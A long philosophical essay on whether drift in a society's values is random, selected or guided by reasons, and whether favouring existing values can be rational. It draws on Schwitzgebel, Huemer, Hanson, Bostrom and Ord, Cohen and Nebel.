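Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining that a single agent takes over the world and optimises it as hard as possible. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and rival powers prevent anyone from imposing their ideal on everyone else. But he warns that a balance of power isn't enough. Good values need some share of the power, though not all of it, because a world divided among many agents who care nothing for us could be as bad as one ruled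 by a single such agent.

One reader of the essay objected that if adding people with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, because each new person slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. But he doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though he would have more relative power. People with different values also trade, invent things and keep agreements.

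The geometric model gives a rough idea of how much drift a tolerant person should be able to accept. Suppose Maria gets on well with a neighbour whose values are 0.5 from hers. If her society's average values start at her own and take a random step of 0.1 each generation, their mean squared distance from hers will reach 0.25, the same as her neighbour's squared distance, after 25 generations. But her neighbour lives among many people who share Maria's values and can resist if he goes too far. If the whole population drifted as far from her values as he is now, there might be few such people left.

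## Is change in values random, selected or guided by reasons?

The argument that drift does harm on average applies only to the extent that values change at random. By definition nobody directs value drift, but it can still have a direction. Societies might tend to adopt values that people have better reasons to hold, or values that help a society survive.

Values that change in a steady direction can end up much further from the ideal than values that change at random. Suppose a society's values are at distance 1 from the ideal and take 100 steps of 0.1. If the steps are random, the mean squared distance rises from 1 to 2. If they all point straight at the ideal, the society reaches it in ten steps. But if they all point the same way, at right angles to the ideal, the squared distance rises to 101, because the steps add up to a length of 10, whereas random steps mostly cancel out. We therefore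 need to know which direction values are moving in, as well as whether they are moving in a steady direction.

There are three main accounts of how values change:

| Account | What moves values | What history should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Accident and fashion | Trends fade or reverse, and separate societies go different ways |
| Selection | Societies with some values outlast or outgrow others | Values that suit the conditions spread, and different ones spread when conditions change |
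| Reasons | People notice moral mistakes and persuade others | Separate societies move towards the same better-supported values and stay there |

Each could be true of some values, or all three could act on the same value at once.

### Random walk or arc of history

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel simplifies the dispute by imagining that a culture's values vary on 26 parameters, A to Z, each from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, as a great good, while another puts it at −0.3 and thinks people should somewhat favour their own race. On the *Random Walk Theory*, the parameters move at random and there is no real moral progress. On the *Arc of History Theory*, they tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the values that are objectively best.

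The theories make different predictions. Suppose the best level of parameter A is +0.8. If the Arc of History Theory is right, societies near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a society at −0.6 should gradually climb towards it, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls levels that attract and hold societies "magnetic". If the Random Walk Theory is right, no level should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and go in both directions.

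He proposes a test in which researchers would survey the moral values of many cultures over centuries or millennia, looking for lasting trends and for levels toward which values tend to be drawn. They might ask whether norms of sexual purity come and go or have relaxed nearly everywhere, and whether societies that come to value democracy usually go on valuing it. The test would be difficult to do well.

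Even random changes can have inertia, so a trend that lasts for decades or centuries may be only weak evidence that the change isn't random. Suppose a trend typically runs for 200 years before it can reverse. A 400-year record then contains only two independent movements, and there is an even chance that both go the same way. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests comparing different cultures. Under a random walk, the chance that ten societies with no contact would all move the same way on one value is only 1 in 512. Such agreement would be unsurprising if nine of them had copied the tenth.

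The limits of the scale could also mislead researchers. A society at −0.9 has little room to fall and much more to rise, so a random walk will probably take it upwards eventually. Researchers would have to check that societies approached a supposedly magnetic level more often than the limits alone would explain.

A magnetic level need not be morally good, either. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with a third possibility, "Capitalist Dominance", in which history has a direction but not a moral one. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that large groups whose members cooperate tend to defeat smaller ones, so loyalties would widen from clans to nations and beyond even if nobody learned anything about morality. The test could therefore provide evidence against random drift without showing whether selection or reasoning caused the change.

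### Evidence of lasting trends

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, collects evidence for a long trend towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. He cites estimates that in what he calls primitive societies, 10 to 30 per cent of people were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Every country has made slavery illegal.

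These figures mostly describe behaviour and law, which can change without any change in values. Better policing, for example, could reduce murder even if attitudes to killing stayed the same. But Huemer also points to changes in what people admire. Men once thought it honourable to fight duels over insults, and rulers earned the title "the Great" by conquering their neighbours.

He gives three reasons for thinking that this was not a random walk. The changes concern many issues but fit one coherent outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society.

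Nine values moving in the same direction would be strong evidence against chance if they moved independently, but if they have a common cause and always move together, they are closer to a single observation. Huemer's list may also depend on his own values. He finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but someone who cares most about piety or obedience to parents could list different issues and describe a long decline. That decline would also be a lasting trend, which we should not find if the Random Walk Theory is true.

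Recent surveys give less support to the idea that societies are converging. In *World Value Drift* (2024), Robin Hanson describes an analysis of 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The countries' values moved further apart overall. Attitudes to homosexuality, euthanasia and children's obedience were among those that diverged most. All three are closely related to how far a group may restrict its members' freedom, and they are among the values on which Huemer's theory most clearly predicts agreement.

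But countries can move apart while going in the same direction. If one rises from 30 to 35 on a scale of liberal values and another rises from 40 to 70, both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 35. Forty years is also a short period for testing a theory about change over centuries. The survey therefore counts against steady convergence in this period but doesn't rule out a shared long-term trend.

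### Are societies discovering moral truths?

Huemer thinks liberal values have spread because they are correct. He compares morality to science. Ancient peoples held many incompatible beliefs about the origin of the Earth, but astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree because there was a truth to find. If there are moral truths and people have some ability to recognise them, we should expect agreement about morality to develop slowly too.

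In the process he describes, values change through a series of small reforms, so no one has to be a moral genius. Most people take their values from their culture, and hardly anyone can accept a view very far from it, but in every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. They notice some of their society's errors and argue for a modest reform. Once people have accepted it, the next generation's reformers can go a little further. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Later reformers, who grew up with Locke's kind of toleration, could extend it to atheists.

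Huemer says that reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions as writers, professors or leaders. This is the weakest part of his account. Intelligent and influential people have also promoted bad causes, and Huemer quotes Aristotle in favour of capturing slaves and Nietzsche in praise of war. His theory requires only that influential reformers be right more often than wrong, but he infers this largely from the fact that values have become more liberal. Unless liberalism is correct, that fact does not show that the reformers were right.

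Huemer replies that liberal values don't look like the product of bias. We would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own families and nations, whereas liberalism requires them to treat outsiders as equals. This gives him some evidence without assuming his conclusion. But a value that opposes one bias can still come from another influence unrelated to truth, such as growing wealth. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits better with the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths.

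### Would learning produce a steady trend?

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson replies to Huemer that a rational person's expectations should follow a random walk. If she could predict that she would think better of democracy tomorrow, she should think better of it today. So only surprises should change her mind, and they can go either way. Huemer reports a steady trend, which Hanson takes as a sign that people were not learning rationally.

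This is correct for an ideal reasoner who absorbs every argument at once, but a population learns more slowly. Suppose the best available arguments support putting some value at 80, while a society's average is 20. Children mostly copy their parents, so each generation closes only a tenth of the gap. The average will be 26 after one generation and 31.4 after two, and it will take about seven generations to close half the gap. The best-informed people may have reached 80 long ago and may now change their minds only when something surprises them, but the average still follows a trend that anyone who knew the arguments could have predicted.

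Someone who knows whether a moral claim is true can predict which way an ideal reasoner's confidence in it will move on average. Suppose she thinks the claim is 50 per cent likely to be true and hears evidence that points the right way 60 per cent of the time. Her confidence will either rise to 60 per cent or fall to 40. If the claim is true, her average confidence will be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 per cent. She couldn't have predicted the rise, because she didn't know that the claim was true. Over many unrelated claims, however, her early errors should lie in different directions, so correcting them should make some of her opinions more liberal and others less so.

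Huemer reports that values have moved in only one direction. He can explain this because he thinks early societies shared biases, such as favouring their own group, and so made similar mistakes. Hanson's prediction explicitly assumes rational learners, and Huemer denies that most people have been rational about morality. A steady trend is therefore compatible with slow moral learning. But we would also expect one if wealth were changing people's values, so we can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right.

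The speed of change is a harder problem for Huemer. In the model of slow learning, the changes get smaller as the gap closes, from 6 points to 5.4 and then 4.9, but Huemer says liberalisation has accelerated in the last two centuries. Hanson points out that if learning caused this, people must have been thinking harder or learning more recently. The spread of schools and newspapers might explain the acceleration, since more people could hear the reformers' arguments. But a defender of moral learning would have to show that values changed faster where and when schools and newspapers spread.

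Hanson prefers to explain the trend by wealth. Studies of national differences find two main dimensions of values, one of which is strongly correlated with average income. Countries move up this dimension as they get richer, and a country whose wealth jumps unusually fast also makes an unusual jump in values. Huemer had objected that past aristocrats were rich and secure but not at all liberal. Hanson answers that a society's wealth and a person's wealth can have different effects. For example, rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones.

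Wealth may also help people learn, by paying for education and leaving time for debate. A country that suddenly grew rich from oil, with little change in its schools or press, would help separate the two explanations. If its people soon became more liberal, wealth alone would probably be enough to explain the change. If they became more liberal only after education and debate had spread, learning would be a more plausible explanation.

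If Hanson is right, value change has a direction, but we have no particular reason to think it is a good one. The change might also be easy to undo, because people who became liberal when they grew rich might become less so if they grew poor.

### How much does moral reasoning contribute?

Historians can't observe what went on in the minds of people who turned against slavery. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the evidence that moral reasoning causes moral progress and conclude that nobody yet knows whether it does. They focus on reasoning as a *direct* cause, where many people reason their way to better beliefs. Reasoning would be an *indirect* cause if only a few people did so and the rest followed because of prestige, law or social pressure.

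Their main example is a theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think people change their minds when they notice that they have treated similar cases differently. Kumar and Campbell rely on experiments about killing one person to save five. In one, people judged a case in which someone pushes a person to his death and a case in which someone flips a switch and a person dies as a side effect. Those who judged the push first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, which might mean that they were trying to be consistent.

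Rehren and Blunden point out that other psychologists have explained this result differently, and that judgements about runaway trolleys may have little to do with attitudes to equality. The effect was also small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas people who turned against slavery reversed their view completely. Small effects could build up if people reasoned about an issue often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people long enough to test this.

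Kumar and Campbell use historical evidence to argue that people's moral beliefs improved after they learned more about those they had mistreated. But a country can become better informed and more tolerant even if the people who learned more are not the ones who became more tolerant. People may also learn about a group because they have already become more tolerant of it. A third factor, such as rising income or pressure to conform, might cause both changes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measurements of what individuals believed and when.

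This criticism is less damaging to Huemer than to Kumar and Campbell, because Huemer relies heavily on a small number of reformers. But to the extent that people follow reformers because of their status, they will adopt the reformers' mistakes as readily as their correct views.

Change in values can be worthwhile even if reasoning causes only a minority of it. Rehren and Blunden suggest that reasoning might count as an important cause if it explained 10 per cent of changes in attitude, but might not if it explained only 1 per cent. The geometric model gives a similar result. At distance 1 from the ideal, steps of 0.1 do good on average only if their average cosine is greater than 0.05. If reasons guide some steps straight towards the ideal and the rest are random, more than 5 per cent of steps must therefore be guided. At 10 per cent, a society would get closer to the ideal until it was about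 0.5 away, where the random steps would do as much harm as the guided ones did good. At 1 per cent, it would drift outwards until it was about 5 away. We don't know which figure is nearer the truth, so we can't say whether change as a whole is a good or a bad gamble.

### Has selection tuned present values?

Maria could not explain why a brother's need should count ten times as much as a stranger's, except perhaps by saying that long experience had brought her country close to the best ratio. Selection could have done this without anyone knowing why the ratio worked. If societies with too little family loyalty neglected their children, and societies with too much fell apart in feuds, the surviving societies would be those with a ratio in between.

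This is a cultural version of the argument from evolutionary adaptation. Bostrom and Ord allow that this argument can meet the reversal test, but only under four conditions. They had biological traits in mind, but the conditions also make sense for values:

- **The environment must be similar.** A craving for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but it makes people ill when chocolate is always within reach. A readiness to fight over insults may likewise protect a herdsman who has no police to call, but get people killed in a city that has them.
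- **The trade-offs must be the same.** A larger brain uses more energy, which matters much less when food is plentiful. Weak family loyalty was probably a disaster for old people who had nobody else to look after them, and pensions have made it less costly.
- **Selection must have had enough time.** Evolution may never find an improvement that requires several mutations at once. Widespread opposition to slavery is only a few centuries old, and women's right to vote is mostly a product of the last one, so few societies have risen or fallen because of them.
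- **What helped people reproduce must also help them live well.** Bostrom and Ord note that cruelty and plunder may have been good for our ancestors' reproduction. In the cultural case, Huemer observes that groups which taught loyalty to their own members tended to expand at the expense of others, which was hardly good for the others.

Caring for young children and keeping promises probably meet these conditions best, since every society has needed them, but hardly anyone proposes to change them. People mostly argue about values for which the environment has changed or on which selection has had little time to act.

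The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a society survives best when family partiality is at ten, but its people live best when it is at eight. Selection will bring the figure to ten, even though people would live better at nine. Maria would be right that the present figure is a local optimum for survival, but she had claimed that it was the best for her country. She could still argue that survival matters so much that the two optima are nearly the same. That is plausible for a small tribe with dangerous neighbours, and less so for a rich country at peace.

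Selection also explains agreement between societies without appeal to moral truth. In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) develop a theory in which adaptation to a common environment makes cultures more alike, although societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more varied. If industrial cities are much the same everywhere, their residents might come to hold similar values simply because those values suit city life.

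### An inherited dislike of change

Selection may have favoured caution about change in general, whatever the values. Joel Janhonen defends this idea in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, a reply to Bostrom and Ord. He argues that people mostly judge by feeling and look for reasons afterwards. He thinks a feeling as widespread as unease about change has probably served us well overall, even if it sometimes misleads. A society that follows a long-established practice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by doing so, because people have already lived with the results, whereas a new practice always carries some unknown danger.

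If Janhonen is right, we can infer less from Maria's failure to explain her preference than Bostrom and Ord suppose. He compares her kind of reaction to disgust, which the bioethicist Leon Kass thought could express wisdom that we can't fully put into words through reasoning. He also finds it unclear whether the burden of proof should fall on those who trust an inherited feeling or those who want to overrule it.

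But the feeling is a poor guide to which values are worth keeping, because people feel it about whatever they are used to. A slave owner in Virginia could have felt the same unease about abolition as a modern Virginian would feel about bringing slavery back. Bostrom and Ord's conditions also apply to the feeling. Caution was especially useful to people who couldn't learn from others who had tried something new, whereas a modern country can often see how a change has worked for its neighbours. Janhonen answers that human beings have not fundamentally changed, so many of their social instincts may still be sound.

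This caution would also do little to prevent slow drift. People feel uneasy about changes they notice, and each generation treats the values it grew up with as normal. A society's values could therefore change greatly over 300 years without anyone feeling more than mild discomfort.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has argued that selection used to keep cultures in working order but has now largely stopped. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he compares humanity to a driver who must keep a car on the road. The faster the car goes and the worse the steering, the more likely it is to crash. Speed stands for how fast a culture's surroundings and norms change, and steering for how much cultures differ from one another and how strongly selection acts on them.

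According to Hanson, the world of three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then nation states have absorbed most of these cultures, and elites around the world now share a single culture. Cultures hardly ever die now because of peace and prosperity. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

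Hanson thinks selection still works well for things that individuals or firms can vary on their own, such as technology and business methods, but badly for norms that everyone in a culture has to share, because few cultures are left to compare. He expects these norms to become *maladaptive*, meaning they make a culture less likely to last. His main example is low birth rates. He suspects that rising mental illness and heavy spending on medicine and education are also examples.

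He expects some norms to drift at random and others to drift predictably towards what people would naturally like if nothing constrained them, as when people who no longer fear hunger want more leisure and less war, work and religion. Predictable drift can continue in the same direction for centuries, and it would look like moral progress to people who like where it is going. Much of what Huemer calls progress could be drift of this kind.

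In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson lists 16 possible causes of modern changes in values. He divides them into "pushes", which make people readier to drop old values, and "pulls", which also suggest what to replace them with. Respondents to his polls on the causes' importance gave the pushes 2.8 times as much weight as the pulls. Loss of religious belief came first, followed by confidence in rational analysis. If most of the causes were pushes, much of the change had no particular direction, and the argument about random shifts would apply. But the polls record what people think happened, and Hanson says he would have preferred to ask historians.

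Hanson's claim that variety has collapsed seems to conflict with the survey in which countries' values moved apart, but both could be true. A few hundred national cultures give selection far less variety to work on than hundreds of thousands of village cultures did, even if the national ones are growing more different. Elites in different countries may also resemble one another more than their compatriots do. But if the differences between countries continue to grow, selection will have more variety to work on than Hanson fears.

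### Does adaptive mean good?

If a culture dies out because its people have too few children and a more fertile culture replaces it, selection seems to be working as it should. *Our Big Oops* predicts something like this. Hanson says that small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of half a million would number about 16 billion after 300 years. The post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view this would be bad. Hanson claims to look at culture from the outside, but he judges the losses he fears, such as the loss of liberal values and innovation, by the standards of his own culture.

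In a comment on the post, Hanson accepts that the worry is about things we value. He says that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. The outside view, he says, is meant to show people that their culture is in danger. He adds that the present culture is so widespread that its fall would do damage nearly everywhere. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants has a reason to want them to be adaptive.

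On this view, being adaptive is a means to other things, and people may have to trade one against the other. Suppose a culture has a 50 per cent chance of lasting and would be worth 10 units if it did. A reform would raise the chance to 90 per cent but remove so much of what people value that the culture would be worth only 4. The expected value would fall from 5 to 3.6, so the reform would be a mistake. If the reform left the culture worth 8, the expected value would rise to 7.2. People therefore cannot decide whether to give up a value just by knowing that it is maladaptive.

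*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, whose author interviewed Hanson, largely agrees with him but points out that the argument may be circular. It holds that our culture will die because it is maladaptive, so we should act to save the parts we hold sacred. But holding things sacred in defiance of selection is supposedly what made the culture maladaptive. If only some of our values are harmful to survival, we could give those up to save the rest, but people would have to agree on which ones to give up.

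The essay also doubts that civilisation will decline as Hanson predicts. Hanson expects innovation to fall with population, but Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think modern institutions for research and education have made innovation depend much less on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap AI with human-level abilities could keep innovation going, but he doubts it will arrive in time. The essay considers that doubt too pessimistic. If Hanson's forecast is wrong, values may still be drifting, but the drift would threaten a culture's survival less.

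If Hanson is right about the past century, people can't defend all their present values as tested by selection, because the values that have changed most since selection weakened are the least tested. Someone who trusts selection should want to return to some older values, or to let cultures compete again, rather than keep the present mix.

Hanson admits that restoring competition between cultures would have major drawbacks. Splitting the world into small, closed groups with very different cultures would slow innovation, and a return of poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm. A person who values peace and comfort could accept everything he says about how cultures used to improve and still refuse to return to those conditions.

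## Can it be rational to favour existing values that are not the best?

Selection and moral reasoning may have improved our values, but neither gives us much reason to think they are the best available. People often want to keep things that are not the best. A woman may love her draughty old house and refuse to swap it for a better one. If she could reasonably feel the same way about her society's values, she could oppose changing them in either direction without claiming that their present level is ideal.

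Nebel argues that people who think all reasons come from desires cannot show that status quo bias is irrational. He also argues that if the political philosopher G. A. Cohen was right about the importance of existing things, people who show status quo bias are sometimes responding to a good reason.

### Theories that base reasons on desires

On *subjective* theories of rationality, our reasons come from our own desires, and no desire is irrational merely because of its object. Many economists rely on such theories and also call status quo bias irrational. To justify that criticism, they need a rule that every rational preference must follow, whatever its object.

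One possible test of a rational preference is whether it would survive full information and clear thinking. But a preference for the status quo often does, and Nebel thinks that simply requiring an ideal person to ignore what is current would explain nothing. If a man wanted less coffee once he knew more about it, his ignorance would explain what was wrong with his original desire. Defining ideal people as people who don't drink coffee would not explain it.

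Another candidate is that preferences should not draw arbitrary distinctions. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. Favouring a value because it is current might seem arbitrary in the same way, but subjectivists can't use Parfit's definition of an arbitrary preference. He calls a preference arbitrary when no fact about the two options counts in its favour, and subjectivists deny that such facts give us reasons independently of our desires.

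They could say instead that a distinction is arbitrary if it matches no real division in nature. Nebel gives two objections. First, a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles relies on a natural distinction, yet her aim seems just as arbitrary as the man's indifference to Tuesdays. Second, the category "what exists now" is no less natural than "me", so a rule against favouring the status quo on this ground would also forbid people to favour themselves.

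Perhaps the status quo is arbitrary when it came about by accident. Nebel tests this with a case he calls Traffic Genie. Suppose British lawmakers originally chose driving on the left for no reason. A genie now offers Parliament a switch to the right without any disruption. The road signs would reverse by magic, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left.

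Nebel denies that the accidental origin explains this. If left-handed lawmakers had chosen the left out of superstition, the choice would have had a motive, but Parliament would have no more reason to keep it today. Parliament lacks a reason because nothing about driving on the left makes it worth keeping for its own sake. Subjectivists can't give this explanation, because it is a judgement about the practice and not about anyone's desires.

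The point matters for values because nobody chose most of them. A value that began by accident could still have become worth keeping. But Nebel's first step does little to show that any value *is* worth keeping, because a theory that gives no grounds for criticising a bias towards the status quo probably gives none for criticising a bias towards novelty either.

### Cohen's conservatism about value

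Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. This view, *conservatism about value*, is not specific to the political right. Cohen was a socialist and thought that justice always outweighs the bias.

Cohen gives three grounds for favouring existing valuable things over better replacements. First, we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. Second, we can value it because of its relation to us, as Cohen valued his old pencil eraser. Third, we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. To illustrate the first ground, Cohen considers someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this person treats the first statue as a mere container of beauty.

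Nebel illustrates the intuition with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's children and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Even if the new children are as good as the old ones, Job has reason to regret the exchange.

If Cohen is right, a person can answer the reversal test without claiming that the present level is the best. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh that damage.

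Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's criticism did not apply to him, because they were discussing the value of consequences and he was discussing how we should treat valuable things. Nebel replies that the two are connected. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and a man could save both by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Fewer people would die if he took it, but the outcome in which he leaves it with her may be better overall, partly because he acts rightly in it. Likewise, an outcome may be better because people in it rightly preserved something.

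### Existence, history or attachment?

Conservatism about value looks a lot like the bias it is supposed to justify. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that people with an irrational liking for the status quo would find Cohen's principle attractive even if it were false. This is a fair warning, but status quo bias doesn't fully explain our reaction to Job. By the end of the story his new children are the status quo, and we still think he should mourn the first ones. If we simply liked whatever is current, we would think he should move on to the new family.

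Love explains the reaction without any general principle about existing things. Nebel accepts that such examples offer only an analogy. They do not show that we have a similar reason to favour a painting or custom that nobody loves.

A thing's history could also explain much of our reluctance to replace it. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) imagine that Michelangelo can destroy his *David* to make an even better statue of Eve from the same rare material. Most of us would want him to leave the *David* alone. But if he had only just finished the *Eve* and could turn it into something better still, that would seem much less wrong, although the *Eve* would exist just as the *David* does. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass points out that people who want to maximise value can accept this. They can say that a thing's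 historical significance adds to its value, so the old statue or building may be worth more than its replacement.

O'Brien argues in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) that our judgements about the usual examples do not favour Cohen's view over ordinary accounts of value. The paper proposes a cleaner test that compares two histories with no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but is destroyed at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. Anyone who prefers the second, after setting aside their own interests, seems to object to the destruction itself.

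Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grants that this isolates a conservative intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong enough to explain how much people care about keeping what they have. It would seem strange for someone to feel no loyalty to anything in their life, but not at all strange for someone to say the two histories were equally good.

Quigley therefore explains conservatism by attachment. People become familiar with the things around them and rely on them, and it hurts to lose them. This would explain why we often want to restore something we have recently lost, and why the wish fades as we get used to its replacement. People can even become attached to something that has never existed. If a couple have spent years designing their dream home, it would be better to build them that house than a slightly finer one they had never thought about.

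On this account, the reason to keep a thing depends on the people attached to it. Quigley sees no conflict between keeping it for this reason and maximising value, because the pain of losing something is one of the harms of replacing it. The account fits everyday loyalty better than Cohen's principle does, but it gives weaker support for preserving values over centuries, since the people attached to them now will be dead.

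### Preferences that change with the status quo

A conservative can seem to contradict herself. Suppose a town has a theatre and could replace it with an equally good concert hall. She prefers the theatre. Had the hall been there first, she would have preferred the hall. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe such preferences as relative to a reference point. If *x*₁ is the theatre, *x*₂ is the hall and the number under the sign shows which of them exists, her preferences are

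*x*₁ ≻₁ *x*₂ and *x*₂ ≻₂ *x*₁

There is no contradiction, because she never holds both preferences at once.

Consistent preferences can still be bad. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that oppressed people may come to want no more than they can expect to get. If favouring what exists is rational, these preferences might seem rational too.

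The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a less extreme example. Erin longs to be a great dancer and trains for years, but fails. She becomes a painter and, to avoid frustration, teaches herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference does not make a painter's life better for her, because it exhibits status quo bias. He relies on the principle that whether one life is better for a person than another cannot depend on which life is more likely.

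Nebel thinks this principle excludes too much. It would rule out transition costs, which depend on what is already in place but can be a good reason to keep it. He proposes to separate good preferences from sour grapes by asking what reasons support them. A woman whose husband dominates her has reasons not to want to be dominated, and getting used to it does not remove them. The relief Erin gets from preferring painting is a reason to *want* to prefer it, but it does not make painting any better. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she would have some reason to go on painting, because she would otherwise lose her sense of herself as a painter. Nebel thinks this reason may be very weak.

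His distinction raises a problem for Quigley's argument, which justifies our tendency to form attachments by saying that people who never accept what they have are likely to be miserable. That is a reason to be accepting, but it does not show that what we accept is good. Similarly, someone might be happier if she stopped questioning her society's values, but this would not be evidence that those values deserved to last.

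Nebel also suggests, more tentatively, that we may need the status quo as a fixed point of comparison. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that "better than" may not form a consistent ranking. Two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, and four years better than eight that are milder again. Continuing this way leads to a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month, which seems better than the life with two years of terrible torture. If options can form circles like this, every option may be worse than some other, and we could decide only by comparing each with a baseline such as the present. But we would then choose whatever improves most on the present, so this argument would not justify keeping the present when there is something better.

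### Are values worth keeping for their own sake?

Cohen's examples are mostly things such as statues and All Souls, the Oxford college where he worked. Nebel's version of the principle includes practices and traditions, and he mentions values once, among the things we perhaps have some reason to accept as given. He does not say which values, and the principle seems to fit some values much better than others.

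In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) develops a narrower view, that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival would be good for it. He is inclined to include friendships, artworks and ecosystems as well as people. He excludes pleasure because we want it for the sake of whoever feels it. This is why nobody tries to keep a particular pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

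Concern for animals is more like pleasure than like friendship in this respect. Erik wants people to care about animals because he wants animals to live well. If a different attitude would do more for them, he should welcome it. Clinging to the old one would mean putting his own feelings before the animals. The same is true of most moral values, such as honesty and fairness, which people hold largely for the sake of others.

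A tradition of hospitality or a style of religious music is more like a friendship. It has its own history, people belong to it, and an equally good tradition from elsewhere would not make up for its loss. Sass gives the example of a constitution, which may be valuable for embodying a people's ideals as well as for producing good government. People can also regret the loss of a *kind* of experience. Nebel thinks that if humans lost the capacity for sexual pleasure, they would still have something to regret even if they gained more in intellectual pleasure. Similarly, a future in which nobody found anything worthwhile in prayer or poetry might be poorer in one respect, even if people had found better things to care about.

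Conservatism about value is therefore more plausible for ways of life than for moral principles. Family partiality involves both. Maria could think the Sunday lunches and shared houses in her country are worth keeping for their own sake, but not her compatriots' reluctance to help a stranger.

### Small changes and large ones

Cohen wanted All Souls to remain *what* it is, but not exactly *as* it is. Pugh and colleagues build on this remark by calling changes that respect what already exists "organic", though they admit that it is hard to say exactly what makes a change organic. The college has installed electricity and plumbing without becoming a different institution, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would spoil it, however slowly it was built. Pugh and colleagues also distinguish improving a thing from replacing it. Parents can love their children as they are and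 try to make them kinder without wanting different children.

This makes Cohen's principle hard to use against the reversal test. The test is strongest against people who object to *small* changes, and a small change in a value usually doesn't destroy it. If Maria's compatriots moved from ten to nine, they would still be devoted to their families.

Whether the principle helps her depends on how the loss grows with the size of the change. Suppose that society gets better by 1 for each point the figure falls and worse by 1 for each point it rises. Suppose also that change in either direction brings a loss because it damages existing ways of life. That loss might be 2 for every point of change, or it might start small and grow with the square of the change.

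| Change in the figure | Damage of 2 per point | Damage of 0.2 × points² |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 | −1 | +0.8 |
| From 10 to 11 | −3 | −1.2 |
| From 10 to 4 | −6 | −1.2 |

In the first case Maria can reject every change, even though, if nobody had any reason to keep things as they are, society would be better at nine. In the second case she should welcome the fall to nine but oppose the fall to four. Cohen's remark about All Souls fits the second case better. On that reading, his principle gives people a reason to resist losing a whole way of life but seldom a reason to reject a small improvement.

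Conservatism can even support change. Pugh and colleagues imagine a husband whose extreme envy is destroying his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He loses an existing trait but keeps a marriage that matters far more to him. Similarly, a religious community might preserve itself by giving up a rule that is driving its young people away.

### How much better must the alternative be?

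Cohen did not say how strong the bias should be. The blogger Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an account of how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. Quigley suggests, purely as a model, that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, so an alternative would have to be more than 20 per cent better before we should choose it. Quigley calls a multiplier of 3 extreme and indefensible.

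A fixed bonus for existing values has odd effects when several changes are possible. Suppose present values are worth 100 but count as 120 with the bonus. A reform that would raise their worth to 121 is acceptable, but one that would raise it only to 110 is not. Someone who applied the rule to each proposal separately would reject two successive improvements of 10 per cent but accept a single large reform with the same result. A conservative would hardly want a rule that favours sudden change over gradual change. She can avoid this by treating gradual reform as improving the same values rather than replacing them, which is another reason to want a clear account of organic change.

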